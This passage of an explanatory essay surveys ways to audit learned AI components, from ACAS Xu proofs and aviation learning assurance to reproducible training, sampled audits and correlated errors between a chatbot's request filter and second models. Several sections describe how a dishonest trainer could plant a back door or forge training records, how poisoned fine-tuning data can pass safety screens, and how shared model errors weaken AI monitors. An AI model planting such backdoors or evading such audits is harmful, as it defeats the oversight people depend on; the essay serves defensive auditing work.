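
How much of this a developer must do depends on the worst effect a failure could have. For some objectives the standard also requires independence, meaning that someone other than an item's author must verify it.

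| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

The independent person may be a colleague in the same office. At Level C, the standard requires independence only for five quality assurance objectives, so programmers may verify their own code.

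This chain breaks for a neural network. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, explain why. In conventional engineering, people design software for other people to understand, but a machine develops the low-level design of a learned component, and nobody can trace that design directly to the component's purpose.

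The request filter's program consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a programmer could trace every line to a requirement such as "multiply these two tables of numbers". But the filter's decisions depend on the weights, and no particular weight implements the rule that high-school chemistry is allowed. Measuring which code has run doesn't help either, because a handful of requests will exercise practically every line, whether the filter is good or bad.

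### Proving one property at a time

Nobody can write a full specification for a network, but people can often list a few things it must never do. Aviation authorities already accept mathematical proof to verify ordinary software, under a supplement to DO-178C, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The best-known attempt to apply such proofs to a network involves ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

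The original ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the limited memory of certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and these fit into three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The networks also respond to situations that fall between those in the table, where a wrong answer could go unnoticed.

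In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to prove them. The third states that if an intruder is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, the intruder must be

- between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away,
- within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- on a heading at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own (3.14 would be exactly opposite),
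- flying at 960 feet per second or more, while the aircraft itself flies at 980 or more.

For every input in that region, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest.

The method looks for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. Each of the 300 units in a network computes max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, so the unit either passes *z* on or outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method can determine whether any input in the region breaks the property. Trying every combination of states would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues avoided most of them by calculating the range of values each *z* could take, which often leaves a unit only one possible state. Trying both states for about 10 percent of the units was often enough to determine the rest. If every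 remaining case is impossible, no counterexample exists.

The third property was proved for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computing. The proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. An earlier certification method tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could not have ruled out a bad answer between tested points.

The proof also doesn't cover an intruder 1,900 feet away, and a network that advised turning into the intruder's path would still satisfy the property. The two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would change an aircraft's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The property is a reasonable check that the network is not absurdly wrong, but advice given at that range could hardly prevent a collision.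 Katz and colleagues left for future work whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so they could not fully guarantee that the proofs were sound.

Thirty-five networks violated the second property, which concerned distant, slow intruders. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. A counterexample to the eighth property exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which was to be corrected by retraining. The method timed out on the seventh property, that a network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically. An auditor would therefore need to examine the choice of properties as closely as the proofs.

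### How far proof tools reach now

Proof tools have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 of them on 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest. The winner settled 3,164, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Each ACAS Xu problem had a limit of 116 seconds, although some originally took days.

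Most of these problems concern small networks or small regions of input. The largest network has 138 million weights, and its problems concern only whether slight changes to the pixels of a given image can alter the answer. The vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as chatbots, have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. Nobody has written a property such as "the network recognises every pedestrian", because that would require a mathematical definition of what pedestrians look like.

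The set of problems closest to the request filter is safeNLP. Its developers took sentences such as medical questions and generated misspellings and paraphrases of each one. A language model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The task is to prove that a classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the versions of a sentence. The developers suggest that networks verified in this way could screen the inputs to larger language systems.

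The classifier has about 4,000 weights. The proof doesn't cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers, or paraphrases that the researchers did not generate and that fall outside the box it covers. Sharma and colleagues' filter is an adapted language model, and an attacker would look for such paraphrases.

Proof tools are also software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition produced at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, after a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. A second tool did so 94 times, and the winner once. When one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the supposed counterexample through the network and check the output. No such simple check exists for a proof, so Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools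 to supply proofs that other programs can check.

Until then, an auditor can run several tools that different teams wrote separately. Writing such a tool now takes little work. The runner-up was written over two months with an AI coding agent. As with other re-implementations, two tools may still share a mistake.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a broader substitute called learning assurance. Since nobody can trace the finished weights to requirements, developers control and document the process that produced them. They first define the range of conditions in which the component may be used, such as altitudes, weather and camera types. They must then show that the data are accurate and represent those conditions, keep the test data separate, justify and record the training choices, and verify both the trained model and the version installed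 on the aircraft. The process also includes an independent check of the data and the learning.

Good test data do support a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a developer draws *n* test examples at random from the operating conditions and measures an error rate *ê*. Then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true error rate *e* satisfies

*e* ≤ *ê* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

With 10,000 test examples and 99 percent confidence, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any model, as long as the developer did not use the test examples to build it.

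The test result also holds only for the conditions from which the examples came. All 50 of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers would pass such a test on ordinary photographs, but the test would not show how they differ on pixelated ones. If a dirty lens or a poor video link can degrade the image in service, the developer has to include degraded images in the operating conditions from the start. An outsider who knows how people will use the component may therefore contribute more by challenging the description of those conditions than by recalculating the error rate.

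SAE International and EUROCAE are turning learning assurance into a standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee began in 2019 by reviewing why existing standards could not be reliably used for AI, and SAE International published the review as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. A ballot on the draft standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. Its page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information and worked use cases as due in June 2027.

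The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will apply only up to Level C or its equivalents, so it would not cover a collision-avoidance network whose failure counted as hazardous or catastrophic. A later issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The committee's slides and web page do not mention an independent assessor. If the standard follows DO-178C at this level, its independence requirement may be met by separate quality-assurance staff inside the company.

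### A simple monitor that can overrule the model

Engineers can also leave the model largely unexplained and limit what it is able to do. Suppose a hospital uses a learned model to recommend infusion rates from patients' records. Nobody can specify the right rate for every patient, but the limiter can sit between the model and the pump and block any rate above the drug's maximum. The probability of such an overdose is then

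*P*(overdose) = *P*(model recommends too much) × *P*(limiter fails | model recommends too much).

The limiter has a full specification, so an auditor can check it thoroughly, and the second factor can be very small even if nobody knows the first precisely.

However, the limiter catches only what its rule describes. It would allow a rate that is below the drug's maximum but far too high for a frail patient. A pump can stop and call a nurse, but some systems have no safe fallback. A model can't switch off while it is landing an aircraft, for example. A monitor may also fail along with the model if both read the same faulty sensor.

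For the request filter, it is hard to write any rule at all. A list of forbidden words would block chemistry teachers and miss an attacker who rephrased the question. The filter is already a monitor for the chatbot, and it is learned because a conventional monitor would not work. A developer can still put conventional limits around it, such as a cap on how many flagged requests an account may make before a person reviews the account.

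### Assessing the argument as a whole

Makers of automated vehicles often combine these kinds of evidence with road tests and simulations in a safety case. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the American standard for judging such a case. Its third and latest edition, from March 2023, adds material on autonomous trucks (UL, 2023). A paper from April 2026, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, pairs UL 4600 with a newer international standard for automated driving.

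According to the scope published by ANSI, the American standards institute, a UL 4600 assessment concentrates on whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. The standard does not prescribe how to design a vehicle or train its models. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* reproduces text describing the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

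ANSI/UL 4600 requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. According to the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's principal contributors, experts on the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence, and may work for the same company.

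An assessor could therefore confirm that the claim "the vehicle detects pedestrians in the rain" is linked to a test report, and leave the developer's team to judge whether the tests were adequate. An assessor employed by the company would also count as first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions, no matter how independent they were of the project.

### What outsiders can still write again

The weights are the only part of a learned component that nobody can write from a specification. Programmers wrote the software around them, and an auditor can have most of it written again:

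- **Data checks.** The rules for removing duplicates, rejecting impossible values and keeping test examples out of the training data are easy to state. A second program can apply the same rules, and the auditor can compare which examples each program keeps.
- **Training code.** The formula for the error and the rule for adjusting the weights are ordinary mathematics. A second programmer can implement both, start from the same weights and the same batch of examples, and check that one step of training gives the same result apart from rounding. (Repeating a whole training run is a separate test, with problems of its own.)
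- **The code that runs the model.** The same weights can give slightly different outputs in different software. The 2026 competition fixed one version of the software as its reference and allowed outputs to differ from a property's limits by up to 0.0001 before it counted a counterexample as wrong.
- **Scoring code.** Small differences here can change the result of a test. The competition's old file format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read the properties, and the programs differed subtly in what they accepted. Earlier contests also forgave small violations of a property's limits, so that in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right.
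- **Monitors.** A conventional monitor such as the pump's limiter is the most straightforward to write again.

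## What does re-running the training prove?

An auditor who can't write a filter's weights from a specification may still be able to repeat the training that produced them. The developer hands over the training examples, code and settings that it says produced the deployed filter. The auditor then runs the training again and compares the new weights with the deployed ones. Engineers already check ordinary software in much the same way.

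### Rebuilding a program from its source

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. A company that publishes both asks its users to trust that the executable came from the source. An intruder on the company's build server could add a back door to the executable without changing the source, and a review of the source would not find it.

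A reproducible build lets outsiders check whether a published executable matches its source. The developer publishes the source together with the exact compiler version, libraries and settings. An outsider compiles the source under the same conditions and compares the result with the published executable, bit by bit. If the two are identical, that compiler does turn that source into that executable. Small things can prevent a match, such as a compiler that writes the date into each file. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that real software often fails this check because many organisations do not record everything needed to repeat a build.

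The compiler is also an executable, and someone may have tampered with it. Karger and Schell described the danger in 1974, and Ken Thompson made it famous in a 1984 lecture. A corrupt compiler inserts a back door when it compiles a login program. When it compiles its own clean source code, it inserts the code for both of these steps into the new compiler. Anyone who rebuilds the compiler with itself gets an exact match, even though both copies are corrupt.

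Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, exposes such a compiler with the help of a second one from an unrelated source. Call the suspect compiler A and the second compiler T. The developer says that an earlier "parent" compiler (often just an older version) produced A. The auditor then

1. uses T to compile the parent's source, which gives a working compiler, stage 1;
2. uses stage 1 to compile A's source, which gives stage 2;
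3. compares stage 2 with A's executable, bit by bit.

If *c*(*s*, *C*) is the executable that compiler *C* makes from source *s*, an honest A satisfies

A = *c*(*s*ᴀ, *c*(*s*ₚ, T)),

where *s*ᴀ is A's source and *s*ₚ is the parent's.

Stage 1 will contain different machine instructions from the real parent, because a different compiler built it from the same source. But both programs do what the parent's source specifies, so they should translate A's source into exactly the same file. If A contains a trick that is missing from its source, stage 2 won't contain it, and the comparison fails.

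The method requires that T interpret the programming language as the parent's source requires, that the parent give the same output every time for the same input, and that T contain no code that would interfere with this job. T can be slow and otherwise useless. Wheeler suggests keeping T secret so that no attacker could prepare for it. He tried the method on a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, a large industrial compiler.

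Separately written programs often share mistakes, as the missile experiment showed, and Wheeler accepts that two compilers could share an ordinary bug. He argues that tampering is different because a trick that copies itself into later compilers takes clever, deliberate programming, and an unrelated team is unlikely to write the same one by accident. The two compilers also need to agree on only one job rather than on a million random inputs.

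A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source, but somebody still has to read the source to check whether it is harmless. Reading source is usually far easier than reading machine instructions.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Training a model is like compiling a program. The data, code, settings and random seed correspond to the source code, the training software and chips to the compiler, and the weights to the executable. An auditor who repeats the training with the same inputs on a different type of chip rarely gets exactly the same weights.

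The reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and in a common 16-bit format the numbers near 65,504 are 32 apart. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the computer rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0.

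Training consists largely of adding up long lists of products. A graphics chip (GPU) does this quickly by splitting each list among thousands of parallel threads, and different chips split it differently. Badash and colleagues found that one generation of Nvidia chips adds products in two groups of eight, while the next adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. For one short sum, one Nvidia chip returned the correct answer, 0.002, and another returned 0.

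Small differences accumulate because each training step starts from the result of the one before. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained an image classifier and adapted GPT-2, an early language model, on three types of Nvidia chip. The weights drifted apart even with the same software version, the same seed and the software's "deterministic" mode. The drift was small compared with the effect of reordering the training data. The distance between two models' weights averaged 1.1 when only the chip differed and 133 when the data order differed.

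A dishonest trainer can still produce a near match when an auditor re-runs the training. In proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the weights at intervals, and the auditor repeats the training in between and checks that the results are close. Later researchers forged such proofs, according to Srivastava and colleagues. Any tolerance wide enough for ordinary rounding differences also allows small deliberate changes, and a trainer who makes one in every interval can alter the model substantially.

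### Making the re-run match

In a method by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Differences between chips affect only the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding normally removes them. It doesn't when a value falls almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on the trainer's chip becomes 2, but 2.5001 on the auditor's becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded any value close to halfway, and the auditor rounds the same way, in this case to 2.

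The auditor ignores the direction of all other roundings because copying it could create a mismatch. If the trainer had 2.0001 and the auditor 1.9999, both would round to 2 without help, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1.

With the log, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for every pairing of the three chips. The auditor had to change at most about 25 roundings per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones, so the trainer has to log far more. For the image classifier, the log grew by at least 91 megabytes a step, or about 7 terabytes over a full training run of 78,000 steps.

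The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. A trainer who knew the auditor's chip could choose which way to round at the contested points and keep the model they liked best. Every model they could choose from would still come from the agreed data. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a trainer could not plant a back door of their choice this way, but leave open what else the trainer could achieve.

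If the re-run does not match, the auditor has to show where the two runs first differ, and the same paper adapts a method for this. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. The trainer hashes the weights at each checkpoint (a saved state of the training), then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. If the auditor's final hash is the same, every checkpoint matches. Otherwise, the two compare the pair of hashes one level down, pick the first that differs, and repeat with the pair below it until they reach a checkpoint. With 80,000 checkpoints, this takes 17 comparisons. A judge can then repeat the short stretch of training just before that checkpoint and decide who is at fault, which also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation.

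*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a more expensive method that needs no log. The team used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, for the company Gensyn. Their software makes every chip add numbers in the same order and treat extremely small numbers the way the least capable chip does. It also keeps the training text in the same order, however many chips share the work. Anyone can therefore repeat a step of the run on an Nvidia or Apple graphics chip, or on an ordinary processor, and get identical bits.

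Training Open-1B took 48 GPUs about a month and 80,957 steps, and the team published a hash for every step. Training was so slow that the team used only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, was trained on. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a standard set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) keeps overhead low by requiring the auditor to use the same type of chip and software as the trainer. In their tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly.

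Badash and colleagues' method requires no extra work from the trainer. They gave Nvidia chips carefully chosen multiplications and worked out from the answers how the chips add, how many digits they keep and what they do with the rest. They wrote simulators that do the same arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The simulators' results matched the chips' bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of small tables of numbers. The auditor only needs to know which chip the trainer used.

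The simulators are slow, however. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, they take most of a minute to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which a data-centre GPU does in well under a millisecond. Badash and colleagues have not yet used them to re-run the training of a whole model.

| | What the trainer must do | What the auditor needs | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Calculate in 64 bits and log close roundings | Any of the three Nvidia chips tested | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual time, and 18 to 96 MB of log per step |
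| Donaghy and colleagues | Use software with one fixed order of addition | A supported graphics chip or ordinary processor | About 5 to 7 times the usual time |
| Xia and colleagues | Use deterministic arithmetic and record every step | The same type of chip and the same software | 1.13 to 1.5 times the usual time (7-billion-weight model) |
| Badash and colleagues | Nothing | An ordinary processor, at 41 to 53 seconds per large multiplication | None |

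An auditor who repeats the training with the trainer's own software also repeats any flaws in that software. Gensyn describes its arithmetic library as proprietary, and checking Open-1B with it is much like rebuilding a compiler with itself. A separately written program that reproduced the same bits would serve the same purpose as Wheeler's second compiler. Simulators like those of Badash and colleagues are a step towards such a program.

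All these methods require the trainer to show the auditor the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing cryptographically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, but such proofs are slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one step of training a small image classifier on 16 images. Their own method trained and audited such a step in about six seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, a newer system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step of adapting a language model.

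### Checking a sample of the training

Repeating a whole training run takes at least as much compute as the original. At the single-server speed Donaghy and colleagues report, one GPU would need about two and a half years to repeat Open-1B's training. Auditors can instead check a random sample of the training segments between consecutive checkpoints.

For each sampled segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Besides the weights, the checkpoint must hold the training procedure's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. The trainer has to hand over the hashes of all checkpoints before the auditor draws the sample, because a trainer who knew the sample in advance could train honestly only in those segments.

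Suppose the trainer altered a fraction *f* of the segments. A segment picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* such segments are all clean with probability (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. The auditor therefore catches the trainer with probability

*P*(detection) = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*.

If the trainer altered 1 percent of the segments and the auditor checks 300 at random, the auditor has a 95 percent chance of checking at least one altered segment. If the trainer altered a fraction *f*, the auditor needs about 3/*f* checks for the same chance, whether the run has ten thousand segments or a million.

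Shorter segments take less computation to re-run. Donaghy and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so a segment of Open-1B would take one GPU roughly a day to repeat. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the segments but take up more storage. Xia and colleagues could save one every five steps because they used LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest unchanged.

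Sampling works much less well against a small alteration. If the trainer altered one segment in 10,000, an auditor who checked 300 segments would have only a 3 percent chance of finding it, and would have to check 9,500 for a 95 percent chance. Checking the other segments may not reveal the alteration, because the trainer may have computed every later segment correctly from the altered weights.

Whether it is enough to check a sample of the training steps depends on the trainer's motive. A trainer who wants to save money has to skip a lot of work, and a few hundred checks will probably reveal it. A saboteur needs to change much less. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to plant a back door, and most steps of Open-1B's training used 1,152 passages of text, so the tampering could fit within one step. They propose that many volunteers each check a few steps, so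 that together they cover the whole run.

Xia and colleagues tried to find more altered training steps with a small number of checks by focusing on suspicious steps. The trainer records the model's error and how much its weights change at every step. The auditor uses about 80 percent of the checks on the 15 percent of steps with the most unusual records. This helped when the researchers secretly quadrupled the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Across three runs, the suspicious group contained 9 of the 15 altered steps. When they skipped the updates instead, it contained 1 of 15.

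They then timed complete audits of another model, with samples large enough to include an altered step at least 90 percent of the time. Compared with purely random sampling, the targeted audits took 49 and 67 percent less time for two patterns of learning-rate changes and 38 percent more time for skipped updates. The researchers set the sample sizes knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor would not know. The trainer also writes the records and could smooth out anything unusual before handing them over.

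The checks worked. In one test, the researchers adapted a seven-billion-weight model for 100 steps and planted two false records and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps to check and rejected the run at the eighth, where the trainer had reported a change of zero but the re-run gave 0.085. The training had taken about 363 seconds. The audit took 145, even though it was partial, because the auditor re-ran several stretches more than once.

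### What a match leaves open

If every step matches, the auditor knows where the weights came from and can confirm that this is the component the developer described. A customer could then be sure that the request filter in service is the one in the developer's report and that nobody added secret examples to its training. Donaghy and colleagues write that their method tells an auditor which biases may be present in a model but does not remove them. If the auditor checked only a sample of the training segments, the result applies only to those segments.

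Even a full match verifies only the part of the training that was re-run. Sharma and colleagues built their filters by adapting existing Claude models. An auditor who repeated the adaptation would have to take the original Claude weights as given, and a flaw in them would appear in both copies of the filter. The auditor could check Claude's own training only if the developer had also kept a replayable record of it.

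A trainer can also choose among honest runs. The random seed affects how a model handles unusual inputs, so a trainer could run the same recipe with 50 seeds, keep the model they prefer and submit its records. The re-run would match those records perfectly. Fixing the seed before training starts, for example by public lottery, would prevent this.

The biggest gap is that re-running the training does not reveal errors in the data. If the developer labelled a dangerous request as harmless, a faithful re-run produces a filter with the same mistake, so comparing the two filters does not expose it. Xia and colleagues state that their method cannot detect harmful data that the trainer declared in advance.

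A match is so useful with a compiler because people can then read the source. Open-1B's training text runs to 400 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 2,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Automatic screening can't guarantee that the data is safe either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that harmful training data can pass a safety screen. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that harmful data can do little damage until someone adds clean data to it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers made models misbehave by training them on harmless or unrelated data. An exact re-run of that training would produce the same misbehaving models.

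## What does a second, separately trained model reveal about the first?

Retraining on the developer's data reproduces any mistakes in that data. An auditor worried about these mistakes could instead ask another team to train a second request filter on its own examples. The auditor would then send the same requests to both filters and treat agreement as evidence that the developer's filter is right.

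Checking a model against a second, separately trained one has the same weakness as re-implementation, because separate teams can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students and the coding agents of 2026 did.

### Two filters that each miss 5 percent

Call the developer's filter A and the other team's filter B, and suppose that each misses a fraction *p* of bad requests. The correlation *r* between their misses is 0 if they miss requests independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones:

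*r* = (*P*(both miss) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Rearranging this gives the share of bad requests that get past both filters:

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

If filters A and B each miss 5 percent of the cases they should catch, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent, of those cases. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6 percent, more than ten times as many. B then catches less than half of what A misses, compared with 95 percent if the misses were independent.

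The auditor can't tell these cases apart by how often the filters agree. Independent filters give the same answer on 90.5 percent of bad requests and the correlated ones on 95.25 percent, so at the same miss rate, the pair that agrees more often is worse. This matters most when there is no answer key. If two yes-or-no models disagree on 4.75 percent of inputs, an auditor who assumes independent errors will calculate that each is wrong about 2.4 percent of the time, but the true rate could be 5 percent.

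A correlation of 0.5 is high but realistic for language models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that models' errors had an average correlation of 0.25 on graduate-level science questions and 0.53 on competition mathematics. The correlation may be different for request filters, since they do a narrower job.

Adding more filters may not solve the problem. Suppose that 2.56 percent of bad requests get past every filter anyone trains, and that each filter also misses its own random 2.5 percent of the rest. Each filter then misses 5 percent, and the misses of any two have a correlation of 0.5, but ten filters together still miss 2.56 percent, barely less than two do. If difficulty instead varies gradually from one request to the next, ten filters with the same individual miss rate and pairwise correlation can together miss less than 0.6 percent. Chen proves more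 generally that with three or more models, correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail at once.

Chen also measured shared failures directly. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

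### How often models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It used stored answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and on the other, Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042. The study measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Leaving out the other questions matters because two good models often agree simply by being correct.

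When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face and 60 percent on Helm. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 12.7 percent and 33 percent of the time.

More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answers. The researchers' regression for Helm estimates that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. This rises to about 74 percent if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared only models from different developers and corrected for the agreement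 that accuracy alone produces.

On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. This should worry anyone who plans to hire a second team, and an auditor would need to ask what that team built its model from.

Random choice may be too low a baseline, because question writers make some wrong options tempting. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) therefore estimated how tempting each question's wrong options were to the other models in their set of 38. On average, pairs of models still shared more failures than this stricter baseline predicts.

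However, the 42 and 60 percent figures do not apply to request filters. A filter has only two possible answers, so two filters that are both wrong on a request always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for filters is how often they are wrong on the same request, which *r* describes.

Models share errors on open-ended numerical questions too. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. The formula for the number of independent answers that *N* correlated ones are worth is

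*N*ₑff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*),

so 30 models with that correlation are worth about 1.65 independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, no number of models is worth more than two. People may be a better source of second opinions: *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

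### Taking a vote

An auditor without an answer key could also commission several models and use their majority answer instead. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tried this with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model answered 98.4 percent of the questions correctly, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

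Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to shared errors. Unequal quality probably contributed too, since the weakest model scored 0.577 and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and their average score of about 0.75.

The legal questions were not unusual in this respect. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every possible group of three from 30 models, and a group's vote beat its best member in about 10 percent of cases. This rose to 19 percent when the best member was picked on half the questions and tested on the other half, which is closer to the position of an auditor who doesn't know in advance which model is best.

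Voting works better among models of similar quality. In Chen's comparison, a group of three different models of similar accuracy scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average than three answers from the single best model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a model trained to score each reasoning step.

Asking the same model again costs less than asking a second one, but it is a much weaker check. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), 53 people each put graduate-level science questions to OpenAI models 50 times. In 77 percent of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, and in 48 percent of those cases that answer was wrong. Discussion between models can also create agreement without accuracy. After three rounds of debate, the estimates in Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams of models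 were 93 percent less spread out, but the models' shared error had barely changed.

### Why separately trained models share mistakes

Some mistakes that models share come from errors in the test. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran image classifiers on 50,000 photographs that people had since relabelled. Of the photographs that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of the whole collection. Only 11 percent of the photographs they all got wrong were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

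Relabelling is the obvious way to find out how much of a correlation comes from wrong reference answers, and the share varies by test. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of their reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 percent, so wrong reference answers can't explain most of the correlation in their test.

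A test's format can exaggerate or hide the failures that models share. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the strongest pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. Rotating the options exposed this preference, most of which came from one small model. Chen found the opposite problem, in which lucky guesses hid shared failures. Without multiple-choice options, every model failed the same ten of 79 questions, but with them, at least one model answered each question correctly.

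Models may also learn the same habits. *LLMs as a Jury* describes a chemistry question to which four models all answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, following the usual convention. The answer key gave the same quantity in different units, as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. It is debatable whether this was a shared mistake or a badly worded question, and an auditor of the request filter would face many such cases.

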